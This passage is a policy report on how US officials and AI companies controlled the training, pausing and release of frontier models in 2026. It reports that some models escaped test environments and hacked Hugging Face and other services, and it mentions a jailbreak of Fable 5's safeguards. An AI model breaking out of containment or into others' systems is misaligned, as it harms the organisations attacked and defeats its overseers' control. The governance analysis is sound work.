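# Government control over starting, stopping and releasing frontier AI models

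## The decisions to start, stop and release a model, and who makes them now

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at least roughly as capable as the most advanced models of its time. A developer creates one in a training run, a computation that lasts weeks or months and produces the model's weights, a very long list of numbers. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model to produce answers or actions, which engineers call inference. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and counts five to ten American firms that build them.

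Frontier AI companies have mostly decided for themselves when to train, pause, release and withdraw their models. That began to change in 2026, when the US government forced a released model offline and then started to clear releases in advance. Some proposals go as far as nationalisation, the transfer of a private company or its assets to the state. Each arrangement moves only some decisions from the company to officials.

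### One model's life, decision by decision

Executives start a model by deciding how many chips to reserve, for how long and for which project. Investors and cloud providers matter most at this point, because a developer cannot start a training run if it cannot raise the money or rent the machines. After that their influence is informal. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out how it manages catastrophic risks in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and neither group has a vote on any model under that policy. Other leading developers publish similar documents, known as frontier safety frameworks. These list the dangerous abilities a company will test for, such as help with making biological weapons, and the precautions it will take if it finds them.

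The next decision is whether to start the training run. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and deployment decisions based on the company's risk assessments, and the officer and the chief executive together make the "ultimate determination". OpenAI's main check comes later, before deployment. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The framework requires safeguards during development only at the next level, "Critical". OpenAI has since gone further, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. It described the full version of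 this as something to build towards.

During a training run, the developer saves intermediate versions of the model's weights, called checkpoints. Runs often fail midway, and engineers restart them from an earlier checkpoint. Safety staff can also test checkpoints. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent evaluation group METR, found that companies typically plan tests during training as well as before and after deployment. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if dangerous properties arise, they will probably do so during training, when they are also hardest to assess. An executive or official with the power to stop a run will therefore often have to decide whether to do so with little evidence.

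The best-documented pause is OpenAI's in the summer of 2026. In July its models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold eleven days later, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI says it made these decisions itself. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first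 public case of a frontier developer slowing a model over cyber concerns.

Staff well below the executives hold some of the power to pause. OpenAI's monitoring system now pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Such a pause covers only one run or test, and even pausing a whole model does not pause the company's research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after 7 August, when new security rules restricted work on Astra, the chips allotted to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent, while the allotment to other models rose by 17.2 per cent. The increase offset about 85 per cent of the drop, so the total for the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed barely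 changed.

A company can use a new model internally well before releasing it. This use is no longer minor. By OpenAI's count, AI agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every workday of human labour by mid-August 2026. Executives decide on internal use much as they decide on training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal use as a separate stage, with close monitoring in place of the sandboxes that contain a model during research.

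Release means making the model available outside the company, either to selected partners (limited release) or to anyone (general release). At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and advises on whether it is safe enough to deploy. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice. A board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI (2025) told governments before the Paris AI summit that this committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Anthropic's board is usually less involved. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a periodic Risk Report and the plans that follow from it, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects some of the directors.

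The process can move quickly. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. It released the model two days later, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as much stronger protections against harmful cyber activity. Those protections had taken weeks to develop, so the two-day interval is little evidence of how careful the work was, but it suggests that an outside body would have had little time to disagree.

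After releasing a model, its developer can still restrict it, by blocking some kinds of request or dropping some customers, or withdraw it. The same executives make these decisions. Anthropic's policy has a detailed procedure for approving risk assessments but no separate procedure for withdrawing a model.

### What outsiders see, and what a developer can undo

A developer can withdraw a hosted model, which customers use over the internet on computers the developer controls, by cutting off access. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall those copies. OpenAI gave this as a reason for caution in 2025, when it twice postponed an open-weight model for more safety tests, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*.

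| Decision | What outsiders normally see | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Commit money and computers | Large deals and building sites, seldom which model they are for | Partly, by moving the computers to other work |
| Start a training run | Little or nothing | Yes, at the cost of the computing already spent |
| Test checkpoints | Results the developer chooses to publish | Not applicable |
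| Pause | What the developer announces | Yes, by resuming from a checkpoint |
| Begin internal use | Reports after the fact | Yes, but not what the model has already done |
| Limited or general release, hosted | The release itself | Yes, for future use |
| Release of open weights | The release itself | No |
| Restrict or withdraw a hosted model | Users notice | Yes |

Outsiders therefore see most when a model is released, and the companies' published rules also cover released models more fully than internal ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet new requirements in California and the European Union, applies to models it has deployed externally and only "in some cases" to internal ones. Anthropic promises somewhat more. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and if it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater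 risks of certain kinds than any it has already analysed publicly, it publishes an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination, and by then the model is already in use. The public version of the report may also be redacted, and only a group of at least 200 employees is guaranteed an unredacted copy.

OpenAI has started to let some outside evaluators work inside the company, but it still decides whether to start, stop or release a model. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced places for evaluators from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged that the pilot looked much more restrictive.

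### How firmly the companies have bound themselves

A company can change the rules it sets for itself. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept that commitment, but the company replaced it in February 2026. Anthropic argued that risk depends on what all developers do, and that if one pauses while the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace.

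Anthropic's remaining commitments are conditional. It commits to delay if it has, or is about to have, a model that can roughly automate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It also commits to matching its competitors' precautions if there is strong evidence that all those near this level have good ones. In other cases, it "would strongly consider" pausing. The board and the Trust must explicitly approve a decision to go ahead if the argument for it rests heavily on the risks that other developers are creating anyway.

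OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Fortune (2025) reported that, under the April 2025 revision of OpenAI's framework, the company would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework again. The staff behind such rules also change. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its catastrophic-risk team in July. OpenAI disputes that report.

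The frameworks can still influence what companies do. OpenAI did slow down in August, at real cost, and Helen Toner, a former member of its board, called the pause a good sign. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reported Toner's view, added that there was no assurance the companies would give themselves enough time in future under market pressure. Anthropic's reasoning also implies that if a firm cannot safely promise to stop alone, the promise has to bind its rivals too. Anthropic writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all the relevant developers, and that this could take the form of national regulation.

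### Four things that "government control" can mean

The weakest form of control is advice. Officials test a model or read the company's evidence and tell the executives what they think. If the government had only advised OpenAI in the Astra case, the company could have released the model on 3 September whatever officials said.

A government with the power to forbid can prevent a company from doing something it wants to do. For example, it may issue a stop order, which is a binding instruction to pause training, restrict a model's use or shut the model down. The company may carry on until officials act. Under licensing, the activity is illegal until an official body permits it, so officials can hold a model back by not answering. The difference matters a good deal when a company can go from a finding of Critical capability to general release in two days.

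A government that can only forbid work on a model cannot decide what the company does instead. When work on Astra stopped, most of the idle chips went to other models, and officials who had barred that work would have had no say in where the chips went. A government needs the power to order a company to use the chips for safety research, start a training run it does not want, train a model for the armed forces or hand over a model's weights.

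Finally, state ownership means that the government owns all or part of a developer or project. How much control this gives the government depends on the rights attached to its stake. A minority stake without votes may bring a share of the profits but no say over any model. A golden share lets the government veto specified decisions, regardless of the size of its financial stake.

### Why ownership and control come apart

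In 2024, many people expected the US government to respond to very powerful AI with a new Manhattan Project, absorbing the private developers into one state programme. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group, made the best-known argument on the question that year, and they thought a takeover unlikely. They argued that policymakers would fear losing the competition that had put American firms ahead. A takeover would also be very difficult, because Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth over a trillion dollars and their AI laboratories were closely tied into the rest of the business. Most importantly, the government could probably get what it wanted without buying the companies.

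They said the government wanted to control particular uses of AI, mainly those that bear on national security, such as cyber operations and weapons development, and to keep the technology from China. It was much less interested in running the commercial side. They listed thirteen sets of measures, from reporting duties and approval of large training runs to board seats and share purchases, and expected officials to adopt them step by step as they grew more worried. They called this process "soft nationalization" and regarded a full takeover as a last resort.

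One critic replied that this treats AI as a normal technology. A government that came to believe in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would find a way past the legal and financial obstacles, the critic argued, and end up with full nationalisation or something that looked just like it. The authors answered mainly that officials might need three to five years to become that alarmed. Officials would try the lesser measures in the meantime, and how well those worked would help determine whether a takeover followed.

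The US interventions of 2026 fit the step-by-step account so far, since officials stopped one model and began to clear others without owning the developers. The critic's point still weakens part of the argument, because expense and legal difficulty deter a government less as alarm rises. The claim that lesser measures would be enough depends instead on which decisions officials want to control. A government can forbid releases from outside the company because they are public. Training and internal use are mostly hidden, so to control them it would need inspectors, reporting duties or its own people in the company.

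Owning an AI company would not automatically give a government control over these decisions. Private shareholders own Anthropic today, and under its safety policy they have no vote on whether to train or release a model. Two company officers decide, and they normally tell the board afterwards. A government that bought the shares without changing that procedure would have no vote either.

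## How the US government came to decide on releases in 2026

American officials gained a say over frontier releases in 2026 without owning any of the developers. They started with an executive order that does not bind any company, then used export law to force one company to take its newest models offline. After that, officials could mostly get what they wanted by asking.

### Mythos and the June order

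In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The company thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), so it gave access to only a handful of organisations. It chose them itself, through a programme for cyber defenders called Project Glasswing. Officials had little formal role. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had promised the Commerce Department's standards institute access to major new models before and after release. The companies still decided whether to release them.

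President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after officials had argued for weeks about how restrictive and mandatory its testing programme should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies build a classified set of tests for cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before even a planned limited release to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

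A developer can refuse all of this. Under one clause, the order does not authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for new models. Trump had little choice, according to Just Security, an online law journal. The order invokes no statute, and courts would quickly have blocked a compulsory scheme without one. Under another clause, companies gain no rights they can enforce against the government, so a developer cannot use the order to appeal the NSA's finding about its model.

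The Congressional Research Service warned that major developers might decline to take part, that officials might define covered models too narrowly, and that the review might be too short to find the risks. The agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme, but the government used a much stronger power ten days after the signing.

### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards.

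Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, then found a jailbreak, a way round some of those safeguards. Amazon's security team reported it to the White House, according to InfoQ (2026). At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell a single company that it needs an export licence for a named item. The letter took effect immediately and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

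The letter covered only foreign nationals, wherever they were, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. US export law can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export, known as a deemed export. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. Even a passport check at login might have failed. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that foreign employees of an American customer may reach a model indirectly, through office software or automated agents that send it requests.

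Anthropic complied but argued that recalling a model over every narrow jailbreak would essentially halt all new releases by all frontier developers. The company still supported giving the government power to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts".

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it came back first because the government could approve its users one by one. Fable 5 stayed offline until Lutnick withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June. He wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either model (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The public regained access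 the next day.

Most of the public evidence on whether the danger was real comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the answer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws that Fable had found in Amazon's report. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested, including a rival's, could do the same. The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the technique over 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, examined both the new safeguards and those in place when Lutnick sent his letter. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily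 strong.

Officials got commitments from Anthropic as well as a software fix. Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other conditions, to look for and address security risks proactively, according to the German broadcaster DW, which cited a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic also promised designated government partners expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to help test them. These promises cover future models and closely resemble what Trump's order had asked developers to do voluntarily.

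### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyses in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown doubts that these powers cover a customer typing questions into a hosted model.

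The first difficulty is identifying what was exported. Export rules cover goods, software and technology, and "technology" means information required to develop, produce or use another item. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had treated model weights as a controlled item, but no earlier rule had treated a model itself that way. The letter also did not identify any item whose development, production or use required Mythos or Fable.

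It is also unclear whether using a hosted model from abroad involves an export. The weights stay on the developer's computers, and the user receives only the answer. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Those opinions were still on its website when the letter went out. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that lawmakers think it lacks that power now. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since legislators sometimes pass a law only to settle doubt about existing law.

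Finally, the rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, while the letter applied to every foreign person. Mayer Brown grants that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but it found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement based on that worry. The firm also raises a narrower reading, which may be the government's best defence, that the department was trying to control the dangerous outputs of two models and was not claiming authority over AI models in general.

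No court had decided whether the department had the power to impose the requirement when Lutnick withdrew it. An Anthropic customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, filed the only lawsuit that Mayer Brown mentions, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Anthropic negotiated instead, which was probably quicker for a company with its main product offline but left the department free to claim the same power again.

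The claim would be very powerful because any large hosted service has foreign users. A licence requirement of this kind can take almost any American model offline until its developer can sort customers by nationality. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading, a developer might also need licences for foreign employees who build or maintain its AI systems, so a letter about exports could disrupt internal use and training too.

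### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to restrict the model before its launch, Axios reported. It was the first time the US government had made such a request of an American AI company. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also spoke to Sam Altman on 24 June and wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

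Two days later, OpenAI released the model to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve each customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. The law firm Steptoe noted that the list of partners was not public and that other companies had no way to apply.

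Officials were holding back GPT-5.6 even though OpenAI considered it ready. OpenAI's own rules did not require this, because the company had concluded that the model did not reach the Critical level for cyber capabilities. Altman said publicly that the company had been planning an open launch that day.

They cited no legal power, so OpenAI could formally have refused. Instead, it called the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", and added that such a process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI seems to have judged that cooperating would be faster than refusing. Fable 5 was still offline, an example of what could happen otherwise. On 8 July, the administration approved a broad launch, according to an Axios report that Adam Conner quotes in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.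 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

### Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

Later in July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that Trump's order had called for, where companies and agencies share information about software flaws and coordinate repairs. Its role in releases is disputed. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, CNBC's sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI would now need explicit government approval for the lists of partners who get early access to their most capable models. One of them said that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving those partners. A White House official denied this. The order's passage on Gold Eagle's work covers finding and patching flaws, not approving partners, and a separate passage invites developers to choose partners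 in collaboration with the government. If CNBC's sources are right, that invitation had become a requirement within about six weeks.

The agencies finished their framework for reviewing models in early August. On 4 August, the White House went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and said it had no plans to publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reported some of the contents, based on accounts from people who had been briefed. A covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Several officials take part in each review, and no single office is in charge. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, where logs record everyone who uses it.

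Officials also encouraged companies to hand over models as close as possible to public release. This makes sense if the aim is to judge the product customers will use, because that product includes the final safeguards. It also means the review comes after the company has trained the model and quite possibly begun using it internally.

The framework does not cover open-weight models. Axios' sources said that it explicitly bars any reading that would restrict them after their release. As far as outsiders can tell, it covers hosted models, whose releases are easier to undo. The case for reviewing a model before release is if anything stronger when the model is open, because nobody can recall it afterwards.

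The secrecy drew immediate criticism. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that "we can’t have secret, voluntary rules" for the world's most important technology (reported in Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). There is a reasonable case for hiding the tests themselves, since a developer that knows them can train its model to pass. A piece in Tech Policy Press accepted that but suggested a public threshold, based on computing power or capabilities, so that developers would know whether they were under review.

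### "Voluntary", or licensing in practice

The White House says that companies take part voluntarily, and one of its officials told CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases". But Lutnick had written that officials worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted by Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*.

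| Step | Legal basis | Who decided | What the company could refuse | Review open to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | The president's general authority | The NSA director on which models count, the developer on whether to take part | All of it | None under the order |
| Is-informed letter, 12 June | Export control law, on a novel reading | The Commerce Secretary | Nothing while the letter stood | Talks with officials, or a lawsuit |
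| GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June | None cited | Two White House offices, with the Commerce Secretary | Formally, all of it | Talks with officials |
| Approval of partner lists, July | None cited | The White House, by CNBC's account, which the White House disputes | Disputed | None announced |
| Framework, August | The June order | Several officials | Formally, all of it | None published |

Dean Ball, who served in the Trump administration and co-wrote Ball and Ramakrishnan's study of entity-based regulation, saw the June order as a licensing system from the start. *What Should Be Done* (2026), which Ball published with the Foundation for American Innovation on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, argued that the order really established an involuntary system of preapproval, and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved it. Ball's larger complaint was that nobody knew what a company had to do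 to pass, including the administration, which did not seem to know what would make it comfortable with the release of a model as capable as Mythos.

Conner, a vice president at the Center for American Progress, a think tank on the other side of American politics, reached much the same conclusion in August. Conner argues that no single step creates a licensing system but that together the steps amount to one, because the administration now sets the standards and decides who gets early access and when the public can have a model. In Conner's account, the export controls are an implicit threat behind every later request. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but objects to using such a power in secret and without clear authority from Congress, because a president could turn it against opponents.

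Ball was about to join OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, and so had a professional interest in how the government treated AI companies. But Ball had made the prediction when Trump signed the order, and Conner, whose politics are very different, came to the same view, which makes it somewhat more credible.

Conner also points to pressure on Anthropic from the Department of Defense. Since February, the department has been fighting in federal court to designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label that can shut a supplier out of military work. The dispute followed Anthropic's attempt to negotiate the terms on which it would supply AI for classified systems. A day later, OpenAI signed its own contract for such systems. Conner believes that OpenAI noticed how the government had treated its rival on both occasions, which is a plausible guess about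 OpenAI's motives. The Pentagon can hurt a developer by refusing to buy its models, but that doesn't stop the developer from releasing them. The dispute does give a reason to wonder whether officials would treat two companies alike. Steptoe reported that Ball could not tell whether the June letter was aimed at Anthropic or came from "extreme national-security hawkery".

Only Anthropic faced anything close to a licensing law, and that requirement lasted 18 days and applied only to foreign nationals. OpenAI faced a request, but it had the same effect as a licence requirement because the company held back its model until officials agreed to the launch. Conner and Ball therefore have the stronger argument for June and July. The period after that is harder to judge because the framework is secret and no developer is publicly known to have refused a review. If one did, the government would have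 to either send another is-informed letter, on legal grounds that might not hold up in court, or let the release go ahead.

In one respect this arrangement is worse for companies than a formal licence, because a licensing statute would normally set out the criteria, set a deadline for the decision and let companies appeal. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could make a modest improvement without a new law by publishing a control that states which technical features concern it, so that every developer would know in advance.

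Secret criteria may also favour the companies that are already ahead. Kristian Stout raised this concern on the day of the order in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026). Stout approved of the order's voluntary approach but warned that a review built on classified tests could "grow teeth later" and become a bottleneck that only the richest firms can get through. As a precedent, Stout cites the 1990s US export rules for encryption, which officials also justified on security grounds.

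Some early evidence supports this. Companies without an invitation to the August meeting did not learn what was in the framework, while their larger competitors could ask questions about it. Early access is also valuable, and about 20 companies got GPT-5.6 two weeks before anyone else. But Axios reported that many companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework, which would spare them the delay. The burden is likely to fall hardest on firms just catching up with the leaders, because they would face their first review without the leaders' contacts or experience. Stout also doubted that any one release adds enough cyber risk to justify its own review, because models improve gradually. However, Anthropic kept Mythos from the public because of what it could do, and OpenAI called GPT-5.6 a "step change" in capabilities.

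### The September Accord and what has followed

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a much milder measure than the administration's earlier ones. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had already disclosed that models had acted outside their test environments, in several cases breaking into other organisations' systems.

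*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the Accord calls for. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that this monitoring works. A committee of the board should oversee all of this and make sure the company fixes any problems. The Accord covers training, which the August framework largely leaves out, but it gives officials no part in deciding whether a model is trained or released.

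The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A signatory that ignored it would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. The text leaves room for later laws or regulations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

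The Accord did not replace the August framework, which was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed some of what outsiders still did not know about the framework, including which models it covers, who has seen it and whether a developer under review may share its model with foreign governments.

A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is now working out how the government should handle the rapid development of AI. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to finish this work, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. If the 120 days began that day, they end in mid-February 2027. The task force has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The last topic could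 include release decisions.

Companies still make some of these decisions alone. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next frontier model by six weeks to develop better protections against unauthorised hacking, and Amodei said the delay could grow if progress by January was unsatisfactory. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company also urged the federal government to adopt pauses in AI training. Such pauses would go well beyond federal interventions so far, which have all concerned who may use a finished model.

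Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chaired the task force's meeting with the six signatories on 3 December. The companies agreed that by 31 December they would form their internal safety teams, hire their auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the same date to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are still voluntary. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have a deadline for hiring the auditors, but the auditors have none for finishing their work.

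## Laws and bills that would let officials order a stop

In June 2026, US officials forced a frontier model offline using an export law that Congress had passed for other purposes. A law written specifically for stopping models would have to set out what must happen before officials can act, which official decides, what that official may stop and for how long, who has to prove what, where the company can appeal, and the penalty for disobeying. Members of Congress introduced several such bills in 2025 and 2026, but none had become law by early December 2026. The European Union already has a similar power over models on its market.

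At least one leading developer, Anthropic, wants such a law, and said so even while its own models were offline in June. Companies also run a legal risk if they slow down together without a government order, which would remove the need for any agreement between rivals. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in September to slow development, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action accusing the two companies, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law.

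### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July with cosponsors from both parties. Much of the bill deals with transparency and outside auditing, but section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. The power therefore covers training and internal use, which the federal interventions of 2026 did not restrict. The Secretary may also limit an order to certain users, purposes or means of access, or allow the model to run only with specified safeguards. In June, a power like this would have let Commerce demand a fix for the jailbreak without sorting Anthropic's customers by nationality.

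The Secretary must find an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as the model giving help with a biological or cyber weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so the risk has to exist now or soon, but the disaster itself may be much later. Under that definition, a Secretary could probably make a case against many models with strong hacking abilities.

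Some of the evidence would come from private auditors. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation". If an auditor judged that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Secretary, who could still decline to act.

A stop begins with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip both by explaining in writing why the risk is too urgent for these steps. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts. To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding and its factual basis. If Commerce has published relevant test methods, it must also apply them to the model. A final order lasts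 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal.

The company can ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define how much evidence is adequate, and the Secretary or a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary runs the hearing. No court may review a provisional order before a final one replaces it, except on constitutional grounds. After that, the company can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which may set the order aside only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Under this test, judges review whether the Secretary reasoned properly rather than decide for themselves whether the model is dangerous.

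The bill is weaker on transparency. Commerce would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so the public might learn of a six-week stop only from the company or its users. Congress would get a copy of every order within three days.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, describes Section 8 as the only way any federal actor may restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause expressly includes the president. A company could ask a court to strike down any restriction that officials imposed on those grounds by other means.

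How much the clause would have changed in June depends on the words "on those grounds". The export letter to Anthropic was based on foreign access. Officials could write a similar letter again, and the company would have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. The clause would therefore make using export controls this way riskier for the government but would not prevent it. Informal requests are even harder to police. The clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, which might include a request like the one OpenAI received about GPT-5.6, but a company that has decided to cooperate will not sue.

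### The AI Kill Switch Act

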